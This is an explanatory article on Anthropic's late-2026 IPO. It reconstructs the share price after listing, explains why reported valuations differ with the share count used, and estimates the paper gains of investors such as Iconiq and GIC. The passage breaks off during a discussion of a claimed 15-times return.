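# Investor, founder and employee gains from Anthropic's 2026 IPO

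## The share sale and the October 2026 reports of who would gain

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company that seven co-founders started in 2021. It makes Claude, a family of AI models that people use as a chatbot and to write software. On 18 November 2026 the company priced its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. Trading began the next day on the Nasdaq, a US stock exchange.

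Some weeks before the sale, reporters began working out who would gain from it. They listed venture capital firms, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, several large technology companies, the co-founders and thousands of employees. Much of what the public knows about these gains comes from anonymous sources who spoke to the press, and some comes from a filing that US securities law required Anthropic to make. The shares have had a market price since 19 November, so anyone can now check the October figures against it.

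### What an IPO changes for existing owners

A private company usually raises money in funding rounds, selling new shares to a few chosen investors at an agreed price. On 28 May, Anthropic announced that it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion in its Series H, the last round before the IPO (Anthropic, 2026). The valuation is the price per share in that round multiplied by the total number of shares, including the new ones.

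This kind of price does not change until the next round, whatever happens to the business. Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) grew by $10 billion in October, to $81 billion, according to the filing figures in AsiaOne's *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $105b offering* (2026). But an outsider valuing a fund's Anthropic shares that month had little information to use except the price from May.

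Once shares trade on an exchange, holders can work out the value of their stake every day by multiplying their share count by the last price. Selling is also much easier, because the exchange already has buyers and holders don't have to negotiate with the company.

A paper gain is the current value of an unsold holding minus what it cost, and the owner gets cash only by selling. The money in an IPO goes to whoever sells the shares. By Anthropic's count, the company sold about 1,103 million new shares and existing holders sold 23.6 million. At $83 a share, the existing holders' part comes to just under $2 billion, about 2% of the total. Nearly all the gains that the press described in October were therefore still on paper after the IPO, and most holders have agreed not to sell for up to 180 days.

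### From the draft filing to the closing

Anthropic took the first formal step towards an IPO on 1 June 2026, when it sent a draft S-1 to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. An S-1 is the registration document a company files before an IPO, covering its business, accounts, risks and main owners. Anthropic submitted the draft confidentially, as US rules allow, so that SEC staff could review it before the public saw it. Anthropic announced the submission in a brief notice without a share count or price, and said only that it now had the option of going public.

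The public waited almost five months for the S-1, which Anthropic released on 26 October. On 22 October, Bloomberg had already published a report on what the main investors stood to make.

Anthropic's first terms, in an amendment of 10 November, were 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $58 billion to $64 billion. Shares in chipmakers and cloud companies had been falling for weeks, and Jensen Huang had suddenly resigned as chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Investors still asked for several times the number of shares on offer, according to a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne. On 18 November Anthropic raised the offer to 980 million shares at $83 each, which brought in $81.3 billion, a third more than the midpoint of the first terms. It was the largest stock-market debut on record, ahead of SpaceX's in June, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic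 valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion* (2026).

The sale grew beyond the initial $81.3 billion because the underwriters, the banks that buy the shares from the company and resell them to investors, used their full option to buy another 147 million shares at the same $83. Such options are routine, and they are worth using when the stock trades above the offer price, as Anthropic's did on its first two days. When the offering closed on 20 November, Anthropic reported a final total of 1,127 million shares and about $93.5 billion, before the banks' fees and other costs. About $91.6 billion of that went to the company.

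Some published totals are larger because they include shares that Anthropic sold privately at the same time. Seven companies bought $26 billion of a separate class of stock at the IPO price: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Adding that $26 billion to the IPO's $81.3 billion gives the $107.3 billion that The Business Times printed on the day of pricing. Adding it to the IPO's final $93.5 billion gives Anthropic's combined figure of $119.5 billion.

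### The share price since listing

Anthropic's first trade on the Nasdaq was at $111.50. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) gives closing prices of $97.17 on Thursday 19 November, $88.91 on Friday and $87.64 on Monday 23 November. The shares fell on Monday even though the Nasdaq as a whole rose about 6% that day because Nvidia had taken Huang back.

AI stocks sold off again on Tuesday, and Anthropic ended sharply lower, according to CNA's *Nvidia, Anthropic end sharply lower as AI selloff resumes* (2026). AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) gives that week's low as $73.85. At that price, anyone who had bought at the first trade was down by a third.

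The price then rose for seven sessions in a row. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026) reports the rise on 27 November, the largest one-day gain until then. On Monday 30 November, the next session, the shares rose 15.9% to $106.45, their first close above $100. These two gains imply a close of about $82.80 on 25 November. The shares had also risen on the 25th, so they must have closed below the IPO price on both the 24th and the 25th.

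AiSeek only summarises other outlets' stories, but its figure of $106.45 is consistent with daily reports in the Chinese business press. The shares rose 4.05% on 1 December according to 第一财经's *龙头科技股涨跌互现，Anthropic收涨4.05%* (2026), nearly 1% on 2 December according to 钛媒体's *美股收评*, and 8.3% on 3 December according to 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨8.3%，收于历史新高* (2026). Compounding those rises from $106.45 gives roughly $121. Early on 4 December the shares stood at $123.93, up 2.39% on the day, according to 第一财经's *Anthropic股价连续7个交易日上涨 盘中创上市新高* (2026). That implies a previous close of $121.04, which matches the compounded figure.

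The stock rose 4.1% over the whole of 4 December, the latest session, according to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as Tech Stocks Sink*. That implies a close of about $126. The stock again moved against the market, which fell 2.4% after a report that annualised revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, had stayed flat at $50 billion for two months. One technology analyst, pointing to Anthropic's healthy growth, told Kiplinger that demand had probably shifted between suppliers rather than collapsed.

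| Date in 2026 | Price | Against the $83 IPO price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | +34% | Canelakes |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | +17% | Canelakes |
| 20 November, close | $88.91 | +7% | Canelakes |
| 23 November, close | $87.64 | +6% | Canelakes |
| Week of 23 November, low | $73.85 | −11% | AiSeek |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | +28% | AiSeek |
| 3 December, close | about $121 | +46% | calculated from 第一财经 |
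| 4 December, close | about $126 | +52% | calculated from 第一财经 and Kiplinger |

An employee with 10,000 shares that cost almost nothing would have had a paper gain of $1.1 million at the first trade, under $740,000 at the low a few days later, and about $1.26 million on 4 December. If a lock-up covered the shares, the employee could not have sold at any of those prices. The price will probably move again before the end of the year, partly because Anthropic joins the Nasdaq-100 on 21 December. Funds that copy this index of large Nasdaq companies will then have to own the stock.

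### What the October report rested on

Many of the investor figures circulating come from Bloomberg's report of 22 October. A Chinese version, 金融界's *造富盛宴临近兑现* (2026), appeared within hours. It contains the same figures from the same unnamed people, so it should not count as a second confirmation.

The report went through the investors one by one, giving some mix of the amount invested, the percentage owned and the value of the stake. For example, Iconiq, a US investment firm, had invested more than $6 billion and held a stake worth about $17 billion. Almost all of this information came from unnamed people familiar with the matter. Anthropic, Iconiq, GIC (the Singaporean fund), Sequoia, Sound Ventures, Menlo Ventures and Lightspeed declined to comment, and Spark Capital did not reply. The only investor who spoke under his own name was Venky Ganesan, a partner at Menlo. He had recalled in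 a June interview how few people wanted to invest in Anthropic when his firm did, but his account does not confirm any of the figures.

People who know the size of a private stake usually work for the fund, the company or one of their advisers, so they are in a position to give accurate figures, but some also have reasons to want a successful bet in the news. Bloomberg contacted the firms before publishing, and its report contains no correction from any of them. This is only weak evidence that the figures are right, because firms that decline to comment often leave wrong figures uncorrected too. The sources were at least right that the S-1 would come within days.

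The figures are also consistent with each other. Earlier press reports valued Menlo's stake at $14 billion, which is 1.45% of $965 billion, and one person put the stake at less than 2% of the company. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone could have calculated one figure from the other.

Rounding matters more. The report put GIC and Sequoia at "about 1%" each, which could fairly describe a stake of 0.6% or 1.4%. At a valuation of $965 billion, those stakes would be worth $5.8 billion and $13.5 billion, so a figure rounded this way shows little more than the stake's order of magnitude.

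The report based its values on the $965 billion Series H valuation, which was already five months old. It also mentioned that some people expected an IPO at up to $2 trillion, in which case Iconiq's stake could double. The doubling is just the ratio of the two valuations, and nobody was named as the source of the $2 trillion figure. Anthropic never mentions the number in the S-1. By 11 November, 第一财经 was running the headline that Anthropic had stopped waiting for $2 trillion and had put raising enough money ahead of a higher valuation.

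The IPO price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion including stock options and similar claims on future shares, or $1.1 trillion without them. At $126 a share, those valuations rise to roughly $2.3 trillion and $1.7 trillion. Whether the company has since reached the valuation hoped for in October therefore depends on whether those claims are included.

### What the S-1 could confirm

A company that misstates its ownership in an S-1 can face lawsuits from the people who bought its shares, which makes the document far better evidence than an anonymous remark. Its coverage is narrow, though. SEC rules oblige the company to name four kinds of owner:

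- anyone with more than 5% of a class of voting shares
- its directors
- its top executives
- any existing holder who is selling in the offering

This produces exact share counts for the co-founders who run the company or sit on its board, but nothing for most venture firms. A 5% holding is worth $48 billion at the Series H valuation, so a fund could own $40 billion of Anthropic and not appear in the ownership table. GIC and Sequoia, at about 1% each, would need five times as many shares to reach 5%, and Menlo and Lightspeed, at under 2%, would need well over twice as many.

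The S-1 therefore neither supports nor contradicts most of the October figures. A fund missing from the table probably owns less than 5%, but the October report had already put these firms far below that, so press reports are the only source for the size of their stakes.

There is even less evidence for what holders paid than for what their stakes are worth. A paper gain is the value of a stake minus its cost, and the ownership table lists share counts but not purchase prices. The reported investments of $6 billion by Iconiq and $3 billion by Sequoia come from unnamed people, and confirming the share counts would not verify those amounts. The evidence on value may improve soon, because large fund managers must regularly report their US-listed shares to the SEC, and some of these stakes could appear in filings during 2027.

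## How the value of a stake is worked out, and what the price assumes

Almost every figure about what Anthropic's owners stand to gain comes from one of four formulas:

- value of a stake = shares held × price per share
- percentage owned = shares held ÷ total shares
- percentage after a new issue = old percentage × old total ÷ new total
- return multiple = value of the stake ÷ money invested

Suppose a company has 1,000 shares, and an investor paid $1,000 for 100 of them. The investor owns 10%, and at $10 a share the company's valuation is $10,000. A year later the company sells 250 new shares to somebody else at $20 each. There are now 1,250 shares, so the investor's percentage falls to 10% × 1,000 ÷ 1,250 = 8%. This fall is called dilution. The investor doesn't lose money in this example, because the 100 shares are now worth $2,000 at $20 each, which is a return multiple of 2.

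The company's valuation has meanwhile risen from $10,000 to $25,000, a factor of two and a half. It rose faster than the investor's stake because the new valuation includes $5,000 in cash from the new buyer. Dividing a new valuation by an old one therefore overstates an investor's gain whenever the company has sold shares in between, and Anthropic has sold a lot of them.

### The stock split and the last private price

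Series H investors paid $589.01 a share. The IPO price six months later was lower, at $83, because Anthropic had split its stock in September.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, reports that Anthropic sold 77.6 million Series H-1 preferred shares in May and June at $589.0095 each. The sale raised $45.7 billion, about 70% of the $65 billion Anthropic had announced for the whole round. On 17 September it split its common stock 10-for-1, turning each common share into ten. The number of preferred shares stayed the same, but each Series H share now converts into ten common shares, which makes the price $58.90 per common share.

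Prices from before 17 September have to be divided by ten to be comparable with later ones. With that adjustment, Series H buyers had 1.41 times their money at the IPO price and about 2.1 times at the 4 December price of about $126.

Changes in valuation overstate the gain on each share. Anthropic's valuation rose 55%, from $965 billion in May to $1.5 trillion at the IPO, but 14 percentage points of that came from an increase in the number of shares. The October suggestion that some stakes could double if Anthropic listed at $2 trillion has the same problem. With about 18 billion shares after the offering, $2 trillion works out at $111 a share, which is 1.9 times the Series H price.

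### Estimating the number of shares

Anthropic gave no total share count in its S-1 of 26 October, but it stated that the 846.8 million shares it had put into its new Public Benefit Fund equalled 5% of its fully diluted shares on 30 June. From those figures, Lichtenberg estimated a total of about 16.9 billion shares.

Fully diluted shares include all existing shares, plus those that stock options, restricted stock units (RSUs, promises of shares to staff) and convertible notes can turn into. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s June Share Price Supports an Implied Value Near $998 Billion* (2026) calculates that 16.94 billion of them are worth $998 billion at the Series H price. That is $33 billion more than the valuation Anthropic announced in May, which implies only 16.4 billion shares. The later date and the S-1's assumption that Amazon converts all of its notes into shares may each explain part of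 the difference.

The share count in the final prospectus covers shares outstanding, meaning those that somebody already holds. According to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), the company had roughly 7.73 billion Class A shares and 5.64 billion Class N shares after the offering, about 13.4 billion in total. Only Class A trades on the Nasdaq. Class N has no vote and belongs mainly to business partners, but Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the two classes as identical apart from voting and conversion, so a valuation has to include both. Leaving out Class N would miss 42% of the company. Three special classes, F, T and E, carry votes but no claim on the company's money, so they don't affect the calculation.

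Adding the new shares Anthropic sold to the June estimate of 16.9 billion fully diluted shares gives about 18.4 billion for November. Anthropic sold about 1,103 million in the IPO and about 313 million in the private sale to technology companies. Dividing the press figure of $1.5 trillion by $83 a share gives 18.1 billion, a difference small enough to come from rounding in the $1.5 trillion figure.

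There are about 18 billion shares on one count and 13.4 billion on the other. Most of the gap is staff options and other awards, which Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, puts at 1.8 billion and 1.1 billion shares respectively. Amazon's notes presumably make up most of the rest.

### Why the reported valuations ran from $1.1 trillion to $2 trillion

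On 18 and 19 November, published valuations of Anthropic included $1.1 trillion, $1.27 trillion, $1.5 trillion and more than $2 trillion. The share price moved over those two days, but the choice of share count affected these valuations as much as the price did.

| Price | Value of 13.4 billion shares outstanding | Value of about 18 billion fully diluted shares |
|---|---|---|
| $83, the IPO price | $1.1 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
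| $97.17, first day's close | $1.3 trillion | $1.7 trillion |
| $111.50, first trade | $1.5 trillion | $2.0 trillion |
| About $126, 4 December | $1.7 trillion | $2.3 trillion |

The table gives $1.5 trillion twice, once for all 18 billion shares at the IPO price and once for the 13.4 billion outstanding shares at the price of the first trade. Both are correct. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) uses the first calculation.

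Some articles switched between share counts. Cameron reported that the valuation briefly passed $2 trillion on the first day and "cooled to $1.27 trillion by the close", a fall of more than a third, but the shares closed 13% below the first trade. The $2 trillion figure is only possible with the fully diluted share count, while $1.27 trillion is the closing price times 13.09 billion, the number of shares outstanding that Anthropic had forecast on 10 November.

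The same thing had happened when Anthropic published its first price range, $70 to $78 a share. Singh, in *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?*, calculates a value of $916 billion to $1.02 trillion using shares outstanding. Using fully diluted shares, Singh gets $1.3 trillion at the midpoint of the range and $1.4 trillion at the top. ABC News used the diluted midpoint in its headline, *Anthropic seeks valuation of about $1.3 trillion* (2026), and Estrada (2026) used the diluted top in *Anthropic sets a $1.4 trillion IPO target*. By midday, published figures ranged from $968 billion to $1.405 trillion, according to Cape Fear Advisors (2026) in *How to Read an AI Headline*, and the filing supported all of them.

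The fully diluted figure is probably the better guide to what investors think Anthropic as a whole is worth. Its staff options have an average fixed price of $2.91, so nearly all of them are worth using, whereas some companies have options that nobody will ever use because the price is too high. Holders would pay Anthropic about $5 billion to use their options, which is small next to $1.5 trillion.

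The fully diluted share count is also the right one for a percentage quoted before the IPO, because the $965 billion valuation only makes sense with fully diluted shares. Subtracting the new shares from the 13.4 billion leaves about 12 billion outstanding before the offering, which would have been worth only about $700 billion at $58.90 each. So when a source said a fund owned "about 1%" and valued its stake at 1% of $965 billion, the 1% was a share of the fully diluted total.

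The safest way to update such a stake is to convert the percentage into shares first. One percent of 16.9 billion shares is 169 million, worth $14 billion at the IPO price. Taking 1% of the $1.5 trillion valuation gives $15 billion, which is too high because the offering has diluted the stake to about 0.92%. Taking 1% of $1.1 trillion gives $11 billion, which is too low because it applies a diluted percentage to an undiluted valuation. These errors are smaller than the uncertainty in a stake reported as "about" 1%, but each is always in the same direction, so it adds up across a list of investors.

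### Why a private price is only a rough guide

Series H buyers received preferred stock, so the price they paid was not quite the price of an ordinary share. Forge Global, a marketplace for private shares, lists the stock's terms as a liquidation preference of one times the purchase price and a 6% dividend that does not accumulate if the company skips it.

A liquidation preference matters when the company is sold or wound up for a low price. The preferred holder can then take back the $589.01 before common shareholders get anything. If the company does well, the holder can instead convert to common stock and receive the same amount per share as everyone else. The stock is "non-participating", so the holder cannot do both. Employees with common shares have no such protection, so $58.90 slightly overstated the value of an employee's share. The size of the overstatement depends on how likely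 a collapse seemed, and it was probably small for a company raising money at a $965 billion valuation. Preferred stock normally converts to common stock at an IPO, which removes the preference.

Prices from trades between private holders were not much more reliable. By July, these trades implied a valuation of $1.2 trillion, according to *Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI* (Dina, 2026). That was about a quarter more than new investors had paid in the round announced in May. But almost nobody was willing to sell, and the price from a handful of trades was weak evidence of what a large fund could have got for its whole stake.

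Amazon and Anthropic must both value Amazon's convertible notes in their accounts, and Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, found that their figures differed by $15.7 billion. Professional accountants at two large companies differed this much over the same contract, so a journalist's estimate of a venture fund's stake deserves a wide margin of error.

### What Anthropic earns and what it has promised to spend

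At any of these valuations, investors are paying mostly for profits that Anthropic has yet to make. The figures reported as of October were third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, an adjusted operating margin of 11% and computing commitments of about $800 billion. The revenue figure comes from *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B* (Wheatley, 2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites Bloomberg for the margin and the first version of the S-1 for the commitments.

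Anthropic replaced all three in an amendment of 2 November:

- Revenue was $16.956 billion, against $11.555 billion in the second quarter and $1.382 billion a year earlier, as Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports.
- The adjusted operating margin was 15%, down from 19% in the second quarter, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.
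- Purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, came to $895.4 billion. Singh gives $900.9 billion from the next amendment, eight days later.

The revenue figure hardly changed, the margin was better than reported, and the commitments were about $100 billion larger. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) notes that the commitments total excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in computing payments, which would take it past $1 trillion.

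The 15% margin leaves out stock-based pay and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations. With those costs included, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. Ignoring the donation charge is reasonable because it used no cash, but ignoring stock-based pay is harder to justify because shareholders bear that cost through dilution.

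Most of the $23.3 billion net loss for the quarter is an accounting charge, so the loss looks much worse than it is. When Anthropic's valuation rises, its convertible notes become more valuable to their holders, and the company must record the increase as a loss under accounting rules.

More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026). The Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, citing Bloomberg, reported in October that Anthropic records the full amount those customers pay, while OpenAI records only its own share of such sales. Comparing the two companies' revenue therefore makes Anthropic look larger relative to OpenAI than it would if both used the same method.

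Four quarters like the third would bring in $68 billion of revenue and about $10 billion of adjusted operating profit. At the IPO price, investors were paying around 22 times that revenue and nearly 150 times that profit. If investors eventually pay 25 times profit, a respectable multiple for a large, mature company, Anthropic would need $60 billion of annual profit to be worth $1.5 trillion. That would take $400 billion of revenue at a 15% margin, or $200 billion at 30%. Buyers also want a return for waiting, so Anthropic would actually need to earn more than this.

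*Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) does a fuller version of this calculation for a price of $2 trillion. It assumes that after next year Anthropic grows as fast as Alphabet, Google's parent, did in its best decade from a similar size. If next year's revenue is about $82 billion, a buyer earns 2.2% to 4.5% a year over ten years, less than the roughly 5% on US government bonds. If it is about $193 billion, the buyer earns 11.4% to 13.9% a year.

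The lower case already looks too pessimistic. Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $81 billion in October, so revenue of $82 billion next year would mean that growth had almost stopped. Under the same assumptions, returns are about three percentage points a year higher at a valuation of $1.5 trillion than at $2 trillion, so someone who bought at $83 would roughly match government bonds even in the lower case. At the 4 December price, returns are about one point lower than at $2 trillion.

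### Whether the valuation is justified

Before the IPO, David Trainer, chief executive of the research firm New Constructs, called it an "unprecedented test of investor gullibility" in a report that Cameron quotes. He also called Anthropic's business model "terribly unprofitable" and described the IPO as a cash-out for Wall Street.

Anthropic's third-quarter operating loss was about 3% of revenue, and the quarter before was profitable, which is hard to reconcile with "terribly unprofitable." Mowshowitz notes that the company had raised $141 billion by the time of the S-1 and still had $131 billion, and that its cash flow in the first half of the year was positive by $3.9 billion. A company that lost money on every sale would not have figures like these. The cash-out charge doesn't fit the offering itself either, since existing holders supplied only 2% of the shares in it, though staff could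 sell other shares on the market from the first day.

Trainer's argument about the computing commitments is stronger. Rijo describes them as running over about two decades, so the $900 billion averages $45 billion a year. *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic made $1.72 of revenue for each dollar it spent on computing in the third quarter, which implies spending of nearly $10 billion that quarter, or $39 billion a year. The average yearly bill is therefore not far above what Anthropic already pays. But the payments probably won't be even, and Anthropic owes them whether or not customers keep coming.

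Anthropic signs multi-year computing contracts because capacity bought at short notice costs much more. It blamed its third-quarter loss mainly on $5 billion of short-notice purchases. Long commitments should therefore raise the margin if demand keeps growing, but they become a fixed cost that is hard to escape if demand stalls. Any judgment of them depends almost entirely on the growth forecast, which can't be verified from the accounts.

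Gerry Tsoukalas, a professor at Oxford's Saïd Business School, made a different argument from Cameron's. Anthropic's 17% rise on the first day was about average for a US IPO, so Tsoukalas thinks it reflects how banks set offer prices more than demand for AI. This seems right, because a first-day rise measures the gap between the offer price and what investors will pay, which can occur at almost any valuation. The rise isn't evidence of weak demand either, and Anthropic had raised both the price and the size of the offering the night before trading began.

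Tsoukalas also doubted that a company with thin margins and hundreds of billions in commitments could be worth $2 trillion, and said the price "assumes it wins at absolutely everything". That is a slight overstatement, because Cape Fear's higher case requires very fast growth next year and then a decade as good as Alphabet's best, but would give buyers a good return rather than just let them break even. Still, the price leaves little room for a serious setback, and Tsoukalas named two possible ones: Chinese competitors with far more researchers, and tighter rules on AI and data centres after the US midterm elections. Price competition may already have begun. Nolan reports that contract discounts and lower prices on new models took about $600 million off revenue between the second and third quarters.

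The supporters Cameron quotes said less about Anthropic's value. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, called the IPO a "watershed moment" that would relieve AI investors and encourage more investment. Analysts at Yorkville Ives & Co. called it a near-term win for the technology sector that should restore some confidence. They expected $3 trillion to $4 trillion of capital spending on AI over the next few years.

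These are mostly predictions about investors' mood, and the early results were poor. The Nasdaq fell 10% in the week of the listing, its worst week since the early days of Covid. More spending on AI could also hurt Anthropic's owners, because part of it will pay for competing models. The one point from Yorkville Ives that bears on the valuation is that Anthropic now has to publish accounts, so investors can check its progress each quarter.

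The best argument for the valuation is the company's growth. Revenue in the third quarter was twelve times that of a year earlier. Net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier were now spending about nine times as much. Quarterly growth did slow, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, but Mowshowitz expected it to pick up again. October's rise in annualised revenue, if repeated for three months, would come to 48%, about the same as the third quarter's growth. This is mildly encouraging because growth had stopped slowing, though only for one month.

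Outsiders will find it harder to judge how long customers will go on like this. Strauss and O'Reilly complain that Anthropic does not disclose how much it earns through each of the big cloud companies or how much it pays them. These companies sell it computing power, resell its models and own some of its shares. If one of them changed its terms, Anthropic's revenue and costs could both move, and shareholders would have little warning.

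The dispute matters most to people who bought recently. Someone who bought at the first trade loses money if the shares fall below $111.50, and an IPO buyer loses money below $83. Series H investors break even at $58.90, so the shares could halve from their 4 December price and still leave them a small gain. The average employee option would become worthless only if the shares fell by almost 98%.

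## Iconiq, GIC and others who first invested in 2025 or 2026

Iconiq is a US investment firm that began by managing wealthy families' money. GIC is a sovereign wealth fund that invests on behalf of Singapore. Both first bought Anthropic shares in September 2025, when the company was already among the world's most highly valued start-ups, and both bought more in 2026. Their gains are large in dollars but modest as a multiple of the money they invested, at least compared with the gain of Spark Capital, which invested in 2023.

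### The rounds they joined

Iconiq led Anthropic's Series F, which raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion, and the fund managers Fidelity and Lightspeed co-led it. Lead investors usually negotiate the price with the company and buy some of the larger blocks of shares. In its announcement, Anthropic also named GIC and Baillie Gifford, a Scottish fund manager, among the significant investors.

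GIC moved up to lead the next round, the Series G of February 2026, with the US investment firm Coatue. The round raised $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finalizes $30 Billion Funding at $380 Billion Value* (2026). Iconiq was one of five co-leads, and the venture capital firm Sequoia also took part.

Sequoia then became one of four lead investors in the $65 billion Series H in May. Anthropic (2026) listed GIC and Iconiq among the round's six co-leads and Baillie Gifford among the other significant investors.

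The table adds the Series E of March 2025, which is relevant to a claim about GIC's returns discussed below. The share prices come from Forge's *Anthropic IPO*, divided by ten to adjust for the September stock split.

| Round | Date | Raised | Valuation | Price per share | $1 invested, at the $83 IPO price | $1 invested, at about $126 on 4 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series E | March 2025 | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | $5.61 | $14.80 | $22.46 |
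| Series F | September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | $14.10 | $5.89 | $8.94 |
| Series G | February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | $25.91 | $3.20 | $4.86 |
| Series H | May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | $58.90 | $1.41 | $2.14 |

Forge also lists some shares in each round at lower prices. Those shares were probably issued when older convertible notes turned into stock, so the table leaves them out.

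Later buyers have lower multiples partly because they held their shares for less time. Money invested in Series E, F and G grew at an annualized rate of 4.3 to 4.8 times up to the IPO, compared with roughly 2 times for Series H. GIC's February 2026 shares grew slightly faster on this measure than its September 2025 shares, although the September shares have nearly twice the multiple.

### Why Iconiq made about 4 times its money

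Iconiq has put more than $6 billion into Anthropic, its largest investment ever, according to 金融界. The report's unnamed sources valued the stake at about $17 billion in October, using the Series H valuation of $965 billion. That is about 1.8% of the company, or roughly 289 million shares at $58.90 each.

At the IPO price, the 289 million shares were worth $24 billion, 4 times the $6 billion invested. *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites Bloomberg for a slightly higher figure of more than $26 billion. That figure may come from taking 1.8% of the $1.5 trillion valuation without accounting for the new shares Anthropic sold in the offering. It would also be correct at a share price of about $90, which is between the closing prices of the first two days. A $26 billion stake is 4.3 times the investment, or a bit less if "more than $6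 billion" means, say, $6.4 billion.

At the $2 trillion valuation that some people expected in October, a 1.8% stake would have been worth about $35 billion, or $32 billion after allowing for the new shares. By 4 December the stake had more than doubled from its October value to about $36 billion, or 6 times the amount invested.

Dilution partly explains why an investor that bought at a $183 billion valuation can have a multiple of only 4 when the company listed at $1.5 trillion, 8.2 times as much. The company had about 13 billion shares at the Series F ($183 billion divided by the share price) and about 18 billion after the IPO. Each Series F share therefore represented a 28% smaller part of the company, and its price rose 5.9-fold rather than 8.2-fold.

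The rest of the difference comes from Iconiq's later purchases. Iconiq has not published how it divided its money between the three rounds, but the following amounts are one division that fits the reported totals:

| Round | Money invested (illustration) | Shares bought | Value at $83 | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series F | $2.4 billion | 170 million | $14.1 billion | 5.9 |
| Series G | $2.6 billion | 100 million | $8.3 billion | 3.2 |
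| Series H | $1.0 billion | 17 million | $1.4 billion | 1.4 |
| All three | $6.0 billion | 288 million | $23.9 billion | 4.0 |

In this illustration, 40% of the money produces about two-thirds of the gain. The overall multiple is the average of the three multiples, weighted by the amount invested at each price.

The real amounts can't be vastly different. If Iconiq invested $6 billion and bought only in these three rounds, it must have put between $1.8 billion and $3.5 billion into the Series F. A smaller investment would have left it with fewer shares than the October report implied, and a larger one with more.

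Buying at higher prices lowered Iconiq's multiple but increased its gain. If Iconiq in this example had stopped after the Series F, it would have had a multiple of 5.9 and a gain of $11.7 billion. By continuing, it ended up with a multiple of 4 and a gain of $17.9 billion. A fund that wants to advertise its multiple might prefer to have stopped, but its clients are better off with the larger gain, unless they could have earned more by investing the other $3.6 billion elsewhere.

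### GIC's stake, its plans and its data centres

GIC has invested more than $4.5 billion for about 1% of Anthropic, according to 金融界. Taking 1% of each valuation gives:

- $9.7 billion at the Series H valuation of $965 billion, or 2.1 times the money
- $15 billion at the IPO valuation of $1.5 trillion, or 3.3 times
- $20 billion at the hoped-for $2 trillion, or 4.4 times

If GIC owned 1% before the offering, dilution to 0.92% lowers the last two figures to about $14 billion and $18 billion. A source for a later press account put the stake at about 1% after the IPO, which would make the $15 billion figure correct. Both accounts can be true, since 0.92% rounds to 1%. At the 4 December price, the stake was worth $21 billion to $23 billion.

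GIC's multiple is lower than Iconiq's, probably because GIC invested more of its money later. GIC's reported totals imply an average price of $25 to $27 a share, close to the Series G price, while Iconiq's imply about $21. This is consistent with their roles in the Series F, which Iconiq led and GIC joined as one of about 20 other significant investors.

GIC intends to keep its shares after the listing, according to CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026). GIC's head of technology investment, Chris Emanuel, wrote on LinkedIn that an IPO is "just one moment in a company’s journey". EconoTimes' *GIC Plans to Stay Invested in Anthropic After Nasdaq IPO* (2026), which quotes the post, describes GIC's approach as investing across a company's whole life.

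Emanuel's post is a statement of intent with no minimum holding or end date, so GIC could sell half its shares next year without contradicting it. The statement is still believable because a sovereign fund has no outside investors waiting for their money back, whereas a venture capital fund normally has to return cash within a set number of years.

GIC also has business ties to Anthropic beyond its shareholding. In August 2026 it partnered with Anthropic and Macquarie Asset Management, the fund arm of an Australian bank, to build data centres, according to 金融界. EconoTimes reports that GIC also backed a venture, announced in May, that helps companies use Claude.

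GIC could therefore profit from both its Anthropic shares and the buildings that house Anthropic's computers if the company keeps growing, but both could lose value together if demand for AI stalls. The $4.5 billion therefore probably understates GIC's exposure to Anthropic, though nobody has published the size of its commitment to the data centres.

### Who made 15 times their money

A week after the IPO, a much higher figure was circulating for GIC. *How Three Investors Turned Early Anthropic Bets Into a 15x IPO Windfall* (Faisal, 2026) retells a TechCrunch report about GIC, Baillie Gifford and Notable Capital, a US venture firm. The article's headline and opening paragraphs give all three a gain of about 15 times, but its account of each firm gives that figure only for Notable, the only one whose purchase fits it.

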